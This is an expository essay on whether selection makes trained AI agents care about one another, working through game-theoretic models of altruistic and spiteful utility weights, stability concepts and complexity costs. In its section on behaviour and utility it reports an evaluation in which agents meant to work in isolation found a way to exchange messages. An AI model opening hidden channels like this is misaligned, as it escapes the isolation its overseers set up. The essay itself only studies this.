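# Does selection make trained agents altruistic toward other AI systems? Other-regarding utilities and the cost of complexity

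## The question and the basic game

Suppose a developer trains many AI agents together, keeps the ones that score well and copies them into the next round. Each agent acts on a utility function, a rule that ranks outcomes. This function may count the other agents' scores as well as the agent's own. After many rounds, would the surviving agents care about one another? Economists have asked the same question about people since the 1970s, in a branch of game theory called the evolution of preferences.

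Selection acts on each agent's own score, but it can still favour an agent that gives up some of its score to benefit another. If others can tell what an agent values, they may act differently towards it, and this can raise its score by more than it gave up. Without such a response, the agent should lose out to one that makes no sacrifice. Others' responses can also favour an agent that wants others to do badly.

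Vallinder and Hughes ran this kind of selection on language models in a 2024 experiment, which *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) summarises. Their agents played a game in which one agent could give up resources so that another gained. In each of 10 generations, the better-scoring half survived, and new agents wrote their strategies after taking advice from the survivors. Under the same selection rule, cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those built on GPT-4o and did not rise reliably among those built on Gemini 1.5. The design could not separate the effect of selection from a bias in how the models rewrote their strategies.

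In *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* (2022), DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton of the Center on Long-Term Risk connected the economists' theory to machine learning. They suggested that agents trained together by reinforcement learning (learning from a reward signal) may come to value or disvalue each other's success, to the extent that their training tasks fit the theory's assumptions.

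### Behaviour, utility and fitness

Behaviour is what an agent does, and it is helpful if it leaves another agent better off. Subjective utility is what the agent maximises when it acts. Fitness is the score that determines which agents the developer copies, keeps or reinforces. These three can easily diverge. In particular, helpful behaviour is weak evidence about utility, since an agent may help another only because doing so benefits itself.

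*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes an OpenAI evaluation from the summer of 2026 in which roughly 1,200 agents, each meant to work in isolation, found a way to exchange messages. Investigators documented cases in which agents helped other agents with no benefit to themselves. As Brennan and colleagues note, such observations do not establish how the agents acquired this behaviour. They also do not establish what the helpers valued, if they valued anything.

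A high average score does not always mean success under selection. Brennan and colleagues give an example in which the environment rewards one action in 80 percent of generations and another in the remaining 20 percent. In each generation, the same action is rewarded for every copy of an agent, and copies that take the other action leave no successors. A lineage whose copies all take the action that is usually rewarded dies out the first time the other action is rewarded. A lineage that splits its copies 80 to 20 grows fastest in the long run, although each copy succeeds only 68 percent of the time. The models below ignore this complication and treat an agent's payoff as its fitness, at least until costs of complexity are introduced.

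The word "altruism" has one meaning for behaviour and another for utility. Biologists use it for the effects of a behaviour on the fitness of the actor and of others, as Alger, Weibull and Lehmann (2019), in *Evolution of preferences in structured populations*, point out, while economists use it for the utility function that drives the behaviour. For a question about what agents value, the economists' sense is the one to adopt. In symbols, agent i maximises

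V_i = u_i + α_i u_j

where u_i is its own payoff, u_j is the other agent's payoff and α_i is the weight on others. A positive α is altruism: the agent will accept some loss to raise the other's payoff. A negative α is spite, and the agent will accept some loss to lower it. An agent with α = 0 is an egoist, and one with α = 1 counts both payoffs equally.

### Selection that acts on utilities

Economists usually study such weights with the indirect evolutionary approach. Güth and Yaari introduced it in 1992, proposing "an evolutionary process where preferences are determined as evolutionarily stable" (quoted in Alger and Weibull 2018, *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*). In ordinary evolutionary game theory, each individual is programmed with a move, and moves that earn higher payoffs spread. In the indirect approach, selection acts on utilities, which produce the behaviour that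 determines fitness.

This gives the model two loops. In the fast loop, agents with fixed utilities meet and each picks the action that is best by its own utility. In the slow loop, the payoffs from those meetings determine which utilities become more common. Only real payoffs count in the slow loop, so an altruist gets no credit for the value it places on its partner's success. Alger and Weibull give the usual justification, that behaviour adapts faster than preferences do.

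*The Indirect Evolutionary Approach* (Güth and Kliemt, 1998) gave the approach its name and applied it to a game of trust. *From Teleology to Evolution* (Berninghaus, Güth and Kliemt) presents a version in which the two sets of payoffs are easy to see. In an example with numbers that fit that paper's conditions, the first player can decline to trust, which gives it a sure 0.4 and the second player nothing. If the first player trusts, the second can reward the trust, which gives the first player 1 and the second 0.6, or exploit it, which gives the first player 0 and the second 1. A selfish second player exploits the trust, and a first player who foresees this declines.

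If the second player has a conscience that lowers the utility of exploiting from 1 to 0.5, it will reward instead, because rewarding has a utility of 0.6. The conscience adds nothing to fitness directly, but a first player who can see it will trust the second player, who then earns 0.6 instead of the 0 a selfish player earns.

Machine learning has a close counterpart in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (2018), in which Wang, Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind trained a population of 50 agents on games that set individual gain against the good of the group. In one game, apples grow only if some players leave the field to clean a polluted water source, which earns the cleaners nothing. Each agent learned from its own reward plus an extra term. A small neural network, which served as a more flexible version of α, computed that term from the recent or expected rewards of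 all the players. On the fast time-scale, the agents learned with this network held fixed. On the slow time-scale, in the version closest to the economists' model, an evolutionary algorithm favoured the networks of agents that had collected more reward for themselves.

The outer loop does not have to involve training. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) models users who each choose an LLM and a prompt for an AI assistant. A user compares results with a randomly drawn peer and copies the peer's choice with a probability that rises with the gap in payoff. In *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026), AI also becomes more or less common depending on whether people adopt it, rather than by reproducing on its own.

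The standard model makes the simplifying assumption that the fast loop has finished, so that agents already play an equilibrium of the game that their utilities define. Torsell's *Egalitarianism and Evolution* drops this assumption. Its bargainers learn over repeated play, and how quickly different pairs learn to agree affects which preferences spread. A developer may also score agents before their behaviour has settled, and equilibrium predictions could then be misleading.

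### The externality game

One small game is enough to show how the competing theories differ. It goes back to Bester and Güth (1994), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, and DiGiovanni and colleagues call it the externality game. Two players each choose a number, which can stand for a level of effort or of resource use. Player i receives

u_i = a_i(κa_j + m − a_i)

The constant m only sets the scale, so m = 1 from here on. If the other player does nothing, player i's payoff is a_i(1 − a_i), which peaks at an action of 0.5 and then falls because any further increase loses more than it gains. The externality κ measures how much one player's action helps or harms the other. When κ is positive, each player's action makes the other's more productive, as when two agents write software that builds on each other's work. When κ is negative, each player's action makes the other's less productive,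 as when two agents draw on one computing budget. DiGiovanni and colleagues let κ range from −2 up to, but not including, 1, and exclude zero. At κ = 1, two players who raised their actions together would gain without limit.

What does an agent with weight α_i do? Its utility, written out, is

V_i = a_i(κa_j + m − a_i) + α_i a_j(κa_i + m − a_j)

The slope of this in a_i is κa_j + m − 2a_i + α_i κa_j. Setting the slope to zero gives the best response:

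a_i = (m + κ(1 + α_i)a_j)/2

The weight enters only through the product κ(1 + α_i). An altruist therefore acts exactly as an egoist would if the externality were larger than it is. It does more than an egoist where actions help and less where they harm, and a spiteful agent errs in the opposite direction. When both players have the same weight α, both play

a = m/(2 − κ(1 + α))

This formula gives two benchmarks, α = 0 for egoists and α = 1 for the efficient pair, whose common action gives both players the highest payoff they can get by acting alike. The efficient pair has α = 1 because each player then maximises the sum of the two payoffs.

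| Externality κ | Pair | Action of each | Payoff of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Egoists (α = 0) | 0.667 | 0.444 |
| 0.5 | Efficient pair (α = 1) | 1 | 0.5 |
| −0.5 | Egoists (α = 0) | 0.4 | 0.160 |
| −0.5 | Efficient pair (α = 1) | 0.333 | 0.167 |

Egoists do too little when their actions help and too much when their actions harm. The loss is about 11 percent of the efficient payoff in the first case and 4 percent in the second. Egoists can still benefit their partners. At κ = 0.5, an egoist's action of 0.667 adds 0.222 to its partner's payoff, half the partner's total, although the egoist places no value on that benefit.

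A player who plays efficiently can also be exploited. If one player is certain to choose 1 at κ = 0.5, the other maximizes its own payoff by choosing 0.75, which gives it 0.563 and its partner 0.375.

### What counts as stable

Suppose every agent in a population uses the same strategy σ, which may be a weight α or a fixed action, and a rare newcomer arrives with a different strategy σ′. Let f(σ′, σ) be the fitness of an agent with strategy σ′ when it meets an agent with strategy σ. DiGiovanni and colleagues use three standard tests, each stricter than the last.

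A strategy is a Nash equilibrium if no newcomer does better against it than it does against itself:

f(σ, σ) ≥ f(σ′, σ) for every σ′

This comparison comes first because a rare newcomer meets almost nobody but residents. Some newcomers will tie, though, and then the occasional meetings between newcomers matter. A strategy is neutrally stable if it is a Nash equilibrium and no newcomer that ties with it gains the advantage in those meetings:

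f(σ, σ′) ≥ f(σ′, σ′) whenever f(σ′, σ) = f(σ, σ)

Such a newcomer cannot beat the residents, but it may match them and drift in. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if every newcomer that ties does strictly worse once it meets its own kind:

f(σ, σ′) > f(σ′, σ′) whenever f(σ′, σ) = f(σ, σ)

Selection then drives the newcomer out. Both loops therefore involve a Nash equilibrium. Each action in the fast loop is a best reply as measured by the agent's own utility, and each strategy in the slow loop is a best reply as measured by fitness.

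The efficient pair gives an example. R(α) is the utility-maximising strategy with weight α. If everyone uses R(1) at κ = 0.5, everyone earns 0.5. Suppose an egoist then enters, and the two kinds of agent can see each other's weights. Solving their best responses together, the altruist plays 0.857 and earns 0.429, while the egoist plays 0.714 and earns 0.510. Since 0.510 is more than 0.5, R(1) fails the first test, and egoists spread. Egoism may not be stable either, because an agent with a modest positive weight might do better against egoists than egoists do against one another.

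### Five answers

Theorists have given five main answers to the question of which weight survives. The first is that if agents can see one another's weights, a weight works as a commitment that changes how the other player acts, and selection favours altruism where actions help and spite where they harm. DiGiovanni and colleagues show, however, that agents with a fixed action can match these altruists and spiteful agents, and that in a single game, even a tiny penalty for computing best responses makes always playing the egoists' action the only stable strategy. A third answer is that the outcome depends on what agents can see. According to *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (Wang and Wu, 2026), Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya found that only efficient outcomes survive when preferences are perfectly visible, while self-interest is robust when they are hidden. DiGiovanni and colleagues also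 argue that complexity penalties can favour other-regarding utility, because an agent that faces many different games may incur a smaller penalty for a single weight than for a separate action in each. Finally, Alger and Weibull show that agents that meet their own kind more often than by chance can evolve a moral concern beyond self-interest, even when nobody can see it.

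## The case for altruism as a commitment

An agent's visible concern for others can gain it more than it loses by changing how they act, as the second player's conscience did in the game of trust. This idea predates the mathematical models of it. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, trace it to Thomas Schelling, who in 1960 discussed how a player can gain by binding itself to a decision rule, and to Robert Frank, who argued that emotions can be useful commitments. *The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality*, which examines Frank's work, adds that such psychology can change how others behave during evolution, so a model that tracks only behaviours may predict the wrong outcome.

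Bester and Güth turned the idea into a calculation, using the externality game.

### One altruist among egoists

At κ = 0.5, two egoists each choose 0.667 and earn 0.4444. Now replace one of them with an altruist of weight 1/3, and let each player know the other's weight. If s_i stands for κ(1 + α_i), the two best responses meet at

a_i = (2 + s_i)/(4 − s_i s_j)

The altruist has s = 2/3 and the egoist s = 1/2, so the altruist plays 0.727 and the egoist 0.682. The altruist earns 0.4463 and the egoist 0.4649.

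The partner does better out of this meeting than the altruist does, and it is tempting to conclude that the altruist has lost. But almost every egoist meets another egoist and earns 0.4444, so the altruist is ahead by about 0.4 percent and its weight spreads. (A developer who scored agents relative to their partners would get a different answer.)

The gain has two parts. By playing 0.727 instead of 0.667, the altruist goes past the point that is best for itself, and if its partner had stayed at 0.667, this would have cost it 0.0037. But the extra effort makes the partner's own effort more productive. The partner, thinking only of itself, moves up to 0.682, and that is worth 0.0055 to the altruist. The same split for three different newcomers shows how much altruism is worth having:

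| Newcomer's weight | Loss from its own action | Gain from the partner's response | Newcomer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0003 | 0.0015 | 0.4457 |
| 1/3 | 0.0037 | 0.0055 | 0.4463 |
| 1 | 0.0363 | 0.0204 | 0.4286 |

When an agent departs from its selfish optimum, its loss grows with the square of the departure, while its gain grows roughly in proportion to it. A little altruism therefore benefits the agent, but an agent that values its partner's payoff as much as its own gives up too much.

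### The stable weight

Which weight survives once everyone has had the chance to change? Suppose that the residents all have weight α. By the best-response formula, a resident's reply to a newcomer's action lies on a straight line with slope ρ = κ(1 + α)/2. Each weight that a newcomer might have leads to a different point on the line, so selection among weights amounts to selection among these points. If the newcomer's action rises slightly and the resident responds, the newcomer's payoff changes at the rate

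(κa_j + 1 − 2a_i) + ρκa_i

which is zero at the most profitable point. The newcomer does not do this calculation, however. It maximises its own utility, taking the other's action as given, and settles where

(κa_j + 1 − 2a_i) + α_i κa_j = 0

These two conditions pick out the same point when α_i a_j = ρa_i. In a stable population, no newcomer does better than another copy of the resident, so the two actions are equal and α = ρ. The stable weight therefore solves α = κ(1 + α)/2, which gives

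α* = κ/(2 − κ)

At κ = 0.5 this is 1/3. For κ between −2 and 1, the newcomer's payoff along the line is a parabola with a single peak, so every other weight does strictly worse against these residents. R(α*) is therefore evolutionarily stable among utility-maximising strategies.

A population of egoists can move toward a weight of 1/3 gradually. The most successful newcomer among egoists has a weight of 0.263. Among residents with that weight, the most successful newcomer has 0.319, and the next has 0.330, with the sequence approaching 1/3.

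When everyone has a weight of 1/3, everyone plays 0.75 and earns 0.469, compared with 0.444 in a population of egoists. An egoist who enters exploits its altruistic partner and earns 0.4649, exactly as the egoist did above, because the same two types are meeting and only which one is rare has changed. This is less than the altruists earn with each other, because the egoist does less than they do and its partner responds by doing less too.

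As DiGiovanni and colleagues remark, the stable weight approaches the efficient one as κ approaches 1, but the payoff does not approach the efficient payoff. In the externality game, a population with weight α* earns a share 1 − κ²/4 of the efficient payoff, which is 94 percent at κ = 0.5 and 80 percent at κ = 0.9. Egoists earn 89 and 33 percent. Altruism therefore recovers most of what egoists lose when that loss is large, though selection stops short of the weight that would be best for everyone.

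### Spite by the same route

Bester and Güth allowed only weights between 0 and 1, so they reported egoism as the stable outcome for negative κ. Egoism was stable in that case only because the model excluded spiteful agents, as Bolle (2000) pointed out in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable? And envy and malevolence?* and Possajennikov (2000) in *On the evolutionary stability of altruistic and spiteful preferences*. If negative weights are allowed, the formula for α* applies to both positive and negative κ.

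With κ = −0.5, α* = −0.2, which makes an agent slightly spiteful. When it shares a computing budget with an egoist, it counts the harm to its partner as a small benefit, so it uses 0.421 where an egoist would use 0.4. The egoist partner then gets less from its own use and cuts back to 0.395, which leaves more for the spiteful agent.

| Payoff | κ = 0.5, α* = 1/3 | κ = −0.5, α* = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
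| Egoist meeting an egoist | 0.4444 | 0.1600 |
| Agent with weight α* meeting an egoist | 0.4463 | 0.1607 |
| Egoist meeting an agent with weight α* | 0.4649 | 0.1558 |
| Agent with weight α* meeting its own kind | 0.4688 | 0.1563 |

The spiteful newcomer earns 0.1607, more than the egoists' usual 0.160, so its weight spreads until everyone earns 0.156. Selection favors the higher individual payoff at every step, yet everyone ends up worse off than at the start. No egoist can get back in, since it would earn only 0.1558.

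Altruism raises the common payoff and spite lowers it in other games too. *Comparative statics of altruism and spite* (2012) finds that when all members of a group place the same weight on others' payoffs, a rise in this weight can lower the group's total payoff only if the equilibrium is unstable. But the commitment argument does not guarantee that selection will move the weight in the beneficial direction.

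### Helping and reinforcing

In the externality game, altruism evolves where actions help the other player and spite where they harm, but only because κ determines both whether one player's action raises the other's payoff and whether it raises the other's return to doing more. Economists call actions strategic complements if more effort by one player makes further effort by the other more worthwhile, and strategic substitutes if it makes such effort less worthwhile.

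In general, the stable weight α on a partner's payoff equals ρ, the slope of the partner's response to one's own action, whether the actions help or harm. Let u(x, y) be any smooth symmetric payoff, with the player's own action first, and write u₁ and u₂ for its slopes in x and y. A newcomer's fitness peaks where u₁(x, y) + ρu₂(x, y) = 0, and its own utility peaks where u₁(x, y) + αu₂(y, x) = 0. At a symmetric equilibrium x = y, so the two u₂ values are equal and, unless they are zero, α = ρ. A partner that would raise its action by 0.3 for each unit of increase in one's own supports a weight of 0.3, and one that would lower its action by 0.3 supports a weight of −0.3.

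A public good with diminishing returns separates the two. Let two agents contribute to a shared code library, with G = a_i + a_j for the total, and let each receive

u_i = 2G − G²/2 − a_i²/4

Contributions help the other agent as long as G is below 2, but each agent's contribution adds less the more the other contributes. Two egoists contribute 0.8 each and earn 1.76 each. If a generous agent with α = 0.5 replaces one of them, it contributes 1, the egoist cuts back to 0.667, and the generous agent earns only 1.694. If the replacement is instead a spiteful agent with α = −0.5, it contributes just 0.5, the egoist makes up part of the shortfall by contributing 1, and the spiteful agent earns 1.813. The stable weight is exactly −0.5, and each agent in a population with that weight earns 1.667. Selection therefore favours agents that place a negative value on one another's success, even though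 contributions help everyone in this game.

The reverse case also exists. Take the externality game at κ = 0.5 and subtract the partner's action from each payoff:

u_i = a_i(0.5a_j + 1 − a_i) − a_j

An egoist still chooses 0.667 against another egoist, because it has no control over the added term, but its action now harms its partner on balance. This is roughly an arms race, in which each side's build-up hurts the other and also gives it a reason to build more. Two egoists each get −0.222. When an altruist with a weight of 1/3 meets an egoist, it restrains itself to 0.545, and the egoist responds by coming down to 0.636. The altruist gets −0.215, which is better than −0.222 because the egoist's restraint outweighs what the altruist loses by holding back. The stable weight is still 1/3, and in a population of such altruists each gets −0.125.

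Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, give a formula that covers all four combinations. They find that for any bias an agent might have, whether or not it concerns other agents, the stable bias has the same sign as the product of three effects: that of the partner's action on one's own payoff, that of the partner's action on one's own return to doing more, and that of the bias on one's own incentive to act. Altruism leads an agent to do more when its actions help the partner and less when they harm it. In a symmetric game, the first and third effects therefore have the same sign, and their product is positive. The stable bias then has the sign of the second effect, which is positive when the actions are complements and negative when they are substitutes.

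The relevant slope is that of a partner's response when the partner has the stable weight, and a strong enough weight can reverse its sign. In *On Evolutionary Stability of Spiteful Preferences*, Possajennikov therefore defines complements and substitutes by how the evolved agents play the game, which may not match the raw payoffs. In the externality game, the sign reverses when κ is above 2, outside the range that DiGiovanni and colleagues consider. At κ = 3, the formula gives α* = −3. The raw payoffs would reward a player for doing more when its partner does more, but a resident that dislikes its partner's success three times as much as it likes its own responds by doing less. The reversal does not occur for weights between −1 and 1, which seem more plausible.

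### How general the result is

*What to maximize if you must* shows that the effect in the worked example is very common and does not depend on that example's formula. Heifetz and colleagues prove that in almost every game with continuous actions, and for almost every family of biases, some amount of bias raises an agent's actual payoff when it plays an unbiased opponent. Their reasoning generalises the table of three newcomers above. An unbiased agent is already at the top of its payoff curve, where the curve is flat, so the change a small bias makes to its own action barely lowers its payoff. The bias also changes the opponent's response, and the effect of that response on the agent's payoff need not be negligible. They conclude that no process in which types with higher payoffs grow faster will lead the population to pure payoff maximisation.

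This is a strong argument against egoism as a default prediction, but a weaker argument for altruism than it may seem. The theorem covers biases of all kinds, including overconfidence and a taste for status, and does not determine which kind a population has available. It also does not determine whether selection favors altruism or spite. If a small amount of altruism raises an agent's payoff, an equally small amount of spite will generally lower it, and vice versa.

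In 2012, Alger and Weibull found when selection favors altruism and when it favors spite. Their result covers any smooth symmetric game where each player's action affects the other and every pair of weights leads to a single equilibrium. In these games, observable egoism is stable if neither player's action affects the other's return to doing more. Altruism emerges if one player doing more raises the other's return (complements), and spite emerges if it lowers that return (substitutes). They predict that, in human history, selection could sustain more altruism in a population that lives by hunting big game than in one that lives by gathering. One hunter's effort makes another's more useful, whereas people who gather scarce food leave less for one another to find.

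A stable weight is of limited interest unless selection reaches it, and *The dynamic evolution of preferences* gives a condition under which it does. Heifetz and colleagues treat types as moves in a game whose payoffs are the resulting fitnesses. If only one type is left after repeatedly removing types that always do worse than some other type, the whole population converges to it. This holds for any starting mixture that includes every type, and under any dynamics in which higher payoffs mean faster growth. The sequence 0.263, 0.319, 0.330 gives a rough idea of this process, but the theorem also covers populations with many weights present at once.

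The mechanism depends little on caring about others. Alger and Weibull describe an example from industrial economics, in which Fershtman and Judd (1987) studied two firms whose owners choose how to pay their managers. If each firm's profit is x(1 − x − y), where x is its own output and y its rival's, this is the externality game with κ = −1. If both owners reward profit alone, each firm produces 0.333 and earns 0.111. But if one owner also rewards sales, that firm's manager will predictably produce more, and the rival firm responds by producing less. Both owners therefore reward sales, and each firm's output rises to 0.4 while its profit falls to 0.08.

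If spite were the only available bias, the stable weight would be −1/3, with outputs of 0.375 and profits of 0.094. Managers on a sales bonus bear their rivals no ill will, but they act as spiteful managers would, only more aggressively. In all these models, the advantage comes from a visible commitment to act in a certain way, and a weight on others is one way to make that commitment.

### Games with two actions

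The rule about slopes applies only when actions can vary smoothly. In many standard games a player can only cooperate or defect, so a small weight on others may change nothing. Salahshour and Couzin (2025) studied this case in *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*. Each player gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. A lone defector gets T and a lone cooperator gets S. An agent maximises (1 − δ) times its own payoff plus δ times its partner's, with δ between 0 and 1, so no agent can be spiteful. This corresponds to a weight of α = δ/(1 − δ). For example, a δ of 0.2 is an α of 0.25.

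Against a cooperator, an agent gets R by cooperating, which its partner also gets. By defecting it gets T and leaves its partner with S. It prefers to cooperate if R > (1 − δ)T + δS, that is, if δ exceeds

δ_C = (T − R)/(T − S)

Against a defector, it prefers to cooperate if (1 − δ)S + δT > P, that is, if δ exceeds

δ_D = (P − S)/(T − S)

An agent below both thresholds always defects, and one above both always cooperates. If δ_C is the lower threshold, agents in between are conditional cooperators, which cooperate when the other agent cooperates and defect when it defects. If δ_D is lower, agents in between are conditional defectors, which defect when the other agent cooperates and cooperate when it defects.

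Salahshour and Couzin simulated 10,000 agents that all started as egoists and met in random pairs. Agents with higher payoffs left more offspring, and one offspring in a thousand received a new, random δ. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where T > R > P > S, egoists always defect. But with T = 5, P = 1 and S = 0, cooperation evolved whenever R exceeded 4.

The line falls at R = 4 because δ_D is 1/5 whatever the value of R, while δ_C is (5 − R)/5, which is below 1/5 only when R exceeds 4. Conditional cooperators can exist only above that line. Below it, every agent altruistic enough to behave differently from an egoist cooperates with defectors and gets 0 from each of them. The general condition for conditional cooperators to exist is R + P > T + S, or equivalently T − R < P − S. This means that a player gives up less by cooperating when its partner cooperates too, which is the definition of strategic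 complements when there are only two actions.

Above the line, the three remaining types chase one another. Let R = 4.5, so that conditional cooperators have δ between 0.1 and 0.2, and take one with δ = 0.15. Two conditional cooperators could settle on cooperation or on defection. In the main version of the model they randomise between the two, and at this δ each cooperates half the time. The payoffs are then:

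| Payoff to | Against a defector | Against a conditional cooperator | Against a cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defector | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Conditional cooperator | 1 | 2.625 | 4.5 |
| Cooperator | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Conditional cooperators earn as much as defectors when the two meet and earn more when they meet each other, so they can spread. Unconditional cooperators then do better still, because they never fail to coordinate. Once cooperators are common, defectors earn 5 from them and return. Salahshour and Couzin's simulations show this cycle repeating, with no single stable weight.

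The mechanism also differs from the one in the externality game. There, a lone altruist gains even from meeting an egoist, because the egoist finds it worthwhile to do more. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an egoist defects regardless, so a lone conditional cooperator neither gains nor loses. To gain, it must meet others altruistic enough to cooperate and be able to recognise them.

The outcome in the Snowdrift game, where T > R > S > P, is more fragile. Salahshour and Couzin found that the population settles just above δ_C, where agents always cooperate. The rule for smooth games would suggest spite instead, because a player's best reply is to do the opposite of its partner, which makes the actions substitutes. Altruism arises here because agents play a mixed equilibrium. Each player's probabilities have to leave the other indifferent between its two actions, so an agent's altruism changes what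 its partner does. With T = 5, R = 4, S = 1 and P = 0, an egoist cooperates half the time with another egoist, but 70 percent of the time with an agent whose δ is 0.1. When Salahshour and Couzin had agents play one of the pure equilibria, in which one cooperates and the other defects, conditional defectors took over. The altruism in this game therefore depends on agents playing the mixed equilibrium, which trained agents might well not do.

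In 2009, the biologists Akçay, Van Cleve, Feldman and Roughgarden also proposed a theory of other-regard that combines the motives behind behaviour with the evolutionary forces that shape them. Salahshour and Couzin place their model in the same line of work.

### What the case assumes

All of these results assume that agents can see one another's utilities. *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (Tu and Juang, 2018) explains that observed preferences let players make commitments and let their opponents adjust to them. Suppose that the egoist in the first example cannot tell that it has met an altruist, and plays its usual 0.667. The altruist then chooses 0.722 and earns 0.441, less than the 0.444 it would have earned as an egoist. Its concern for its partner no longer changes the egoist's choice, so it only lowers the altruist's own payoff. Agents might also find ways to fake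 such concern.

The results also assume that every agent best-responds by its own utility. The altruist gains only if its partner adjusts, and the spiteful agent only if its partner gives way. An egoist that knew whom it was facing but kept to 0.667 anyway would leave the altruist with the same 0.441. DiGiovanni and colleagues object that the models of Bester and Güth and of Possajennikov rule out such agents, because a strategy in them is a weight and an agent cannot choose an action and hold to it whoever its partner is.

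## The case that fixed actions displace other-regarding utility

An agent can commit itself without caring about anyone, by choosing an action and keeping to it whatever its partner values. In the externality game at κ = 0.5, an agent that always plays 0.727 gets the same reply from an egoist as an altruist with a weight of 1/3 does, and earns the same payoff of 0.4463. Against an egoist, the best fixed action is 0.714, which earns 0.4464, the same as the most successful altruist earns.

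DiGiovanni and colleagues base their objection on such agents. They write B(a) for the strategy that plays action a against everyone, and they let these strategies compete with the utility-maximising strategies R(α). Playing a fixed action lets an agent commit and protects it from other agents' commitments.

### Why best-responding can be exploited

The protection is easiest to see with spite. At κ = −0.5, the spiteful newcomer with α = −0.2 gains only because cutting back is an egoist's best reply to it. Suppose the partner instead ignores the newcomer's utility and keeps to the egoists' usual 0.4:

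| Partner of the spiteful newcomer | Newcomer's action | Partner's action | Newcomer's payoff | Partner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egoist that best-responds | 0.421 | 0.395 | 0.1607 | 0.1558 |
| Agent fixed at 0.4 | 0.420 | 0.400 | 0.1596 | 0.1560 |

The newcomer earns less against the fixed agent than the 0.1600 that residents earn with one another, so spite no longer spreads. The fixed agent also does slightly better against the newcomer than the egoist does. Anyone can exploit an agent that always best-responds by making a commitment it can see, but this doesn't work on an agent whose action is fixed.

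### Stability without costs

What survives when both kinds of strategy are available? DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that everyone knows a fixed agent's action before play, just as everyone knows a utility-maximiser's weight. A utility-maximiser best-responds to the known action of a fixed agent, and two utility-maximisers play the equilibrium that their weights define. Proposition 1 covers any symmetric two-player game that meets three assumptions:

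1. Any two weights lead to exactly one equilibrium.
2. For any weight, there is exactly one best response to each action of the partner.
3. Against a partner with any given weight, every action is one that some weight of the agent's own would lead it to play.

The third has a harmless exception in the externality game. Against R(1/3) at κ = 0.5, no weight leads an agent to play exactly −1.5, but that action would earn −3.75, so no agent would gain from being able to play it.

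Let a₀ be the action that egoists play with each other and u₀ the payoff they get. At κ = 0.5, a₀ = 0.667 and u₀ = 0.444. According to Proposition 1, the Nash equilibria are B(a₀) and every R(α) that is already an equilibrium among utility-maximisers. B(a₀) is neutrally stable, and R(α) is neutrally stable if it was neutrally stable before fixed actions were allowed. No strategy is evolutionarily stable.

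In the proof for B(a₀), a₀ is the equilibrium of the selfish game, so no reply to it earns more than u₀. No other fixed action can be an equilibrium, because any other action that was the most profitable reply to itself would be a second selfish equilibrium, which the first assumption excludes. By the second assumption, a newcomer can tie with B(a₀) only by playing a₀ against it. A utility-maximiser that does this, such as an egoist, also plays a₀ with its own kind. Both players then earn u₀ in every meeting, so the newcomer does neither better nor worse than B(a₀).

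For R(α), suppose that no other weight does better against a population with weight α, and let a newcomer with a fixed action a enter. The residents best-respond to a. By the third assumption, some weight β would have led a utility-maximiser to play a against these residents, and they would have given it the same reply. The fixed agent therefore earns what R(β) would have earned, which is no more than the residents earn with one another:

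f(B(a), R(α)) = f(R(β), R(α)) ≤ f(R(α), R(α))

Fixed actions therefore give newcomers a new way to tie with the residents, but not to beat them. An agent that always plays the residents' equilibrium action gets the same payoff as a resident in every meeting, including meetings with its own kind. Altruism at the stable weight α* still survives, but it is no longer the only strategy that does, because selection does not remove these agents.

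### Drift away from altruism and back

At κ = 0.5, the imitator of R(1/3) is B(0.75). Both earn 0.469 against either type, so their shares of the population can change only by chance. In standard models of drift, a single neutral newcomer in a population of 100 agents has a 1 in 100 chance of eventually replacing everyone else.

Altruists and B(0.75) agents respond differently to a third type. When an agent does less than 0.75, altruists also do less, which makes the deviation unprofitable. B(0.75) agents keep playing 0.75. Once they are common, a newcomer that plays 0.6875 earns 0.4727 against them, more than the 0.469 that B(0.75) agents earn with each other. After 0.6875 has spread, the best reply is 0.672, and once that has spread, it is 0.668. Each step closes three quarters of the remaining distance to the selfish action, 0.667, while the common payoff falls from 0.469 to 0.451, then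 to 0.446 and 0.444.

This slide can begin while most of the population is still altruistic. If a tenth of the agents are B(0.75) and the rest are R(1/3), the most profitable fixed action is already 0.743, and if the population is split evenly, it is 0.716. The altruists' responses deter deviation only when an agent meets an altruist.

Drift can also bring altruism back. Egoists that best-respond do as well as B(0.667) in a population that plays the selfish action, so they may accumulate there by chance. A slightly altruistic newcomer then gains from their responses to it, and the weight agents place on others' payoffs can rise again. Without a complexity cost, a population may therefore move back and forth between altruism and fixed selfish play.

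### Any cost of optimising breaks the tie

DiGiovanni and colleagues then charge agents for complexity. A utility-maximiser has to work out a best response to each partner, whereas a fixed agent does not, so they subtract a cost ε_R from the fitness of every utility-maximiser:

f(σ, σ′) = payoff of σ against σ′ − ε_R, if σ is a utility-maximising strategy

Fixed-action strategies incur no complexity penalty. By Proposition 2, for any ε_R above zero, B(a₀) is the only Nash equilibrium, and it is evolutionarily stable. The proof requires only the first two assumptions.

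No population of utility-maximisers is an equilibrium any more. Suppose everyone uses R(α) and plays the action a with one another. B(a) gets the same reply and the same payoff as the residents, but avoids the cost:

f(B(a), R(α)) = f(R(α), R(α)) + ε_R

The imitator that could previously only drift in now has a steady advantage. No fixed action other than a₀ is an equilibrium either, because, as before, some other fixed action is a better reply to it. The only remaining candidate is B(a₀), against which every other fixed action earns less than u₀ and a utility-maximiser earns at most u₀ − ε_R. Every newcomer does strictly worse than the residents, so B(a₀) is evolutionarily stable.

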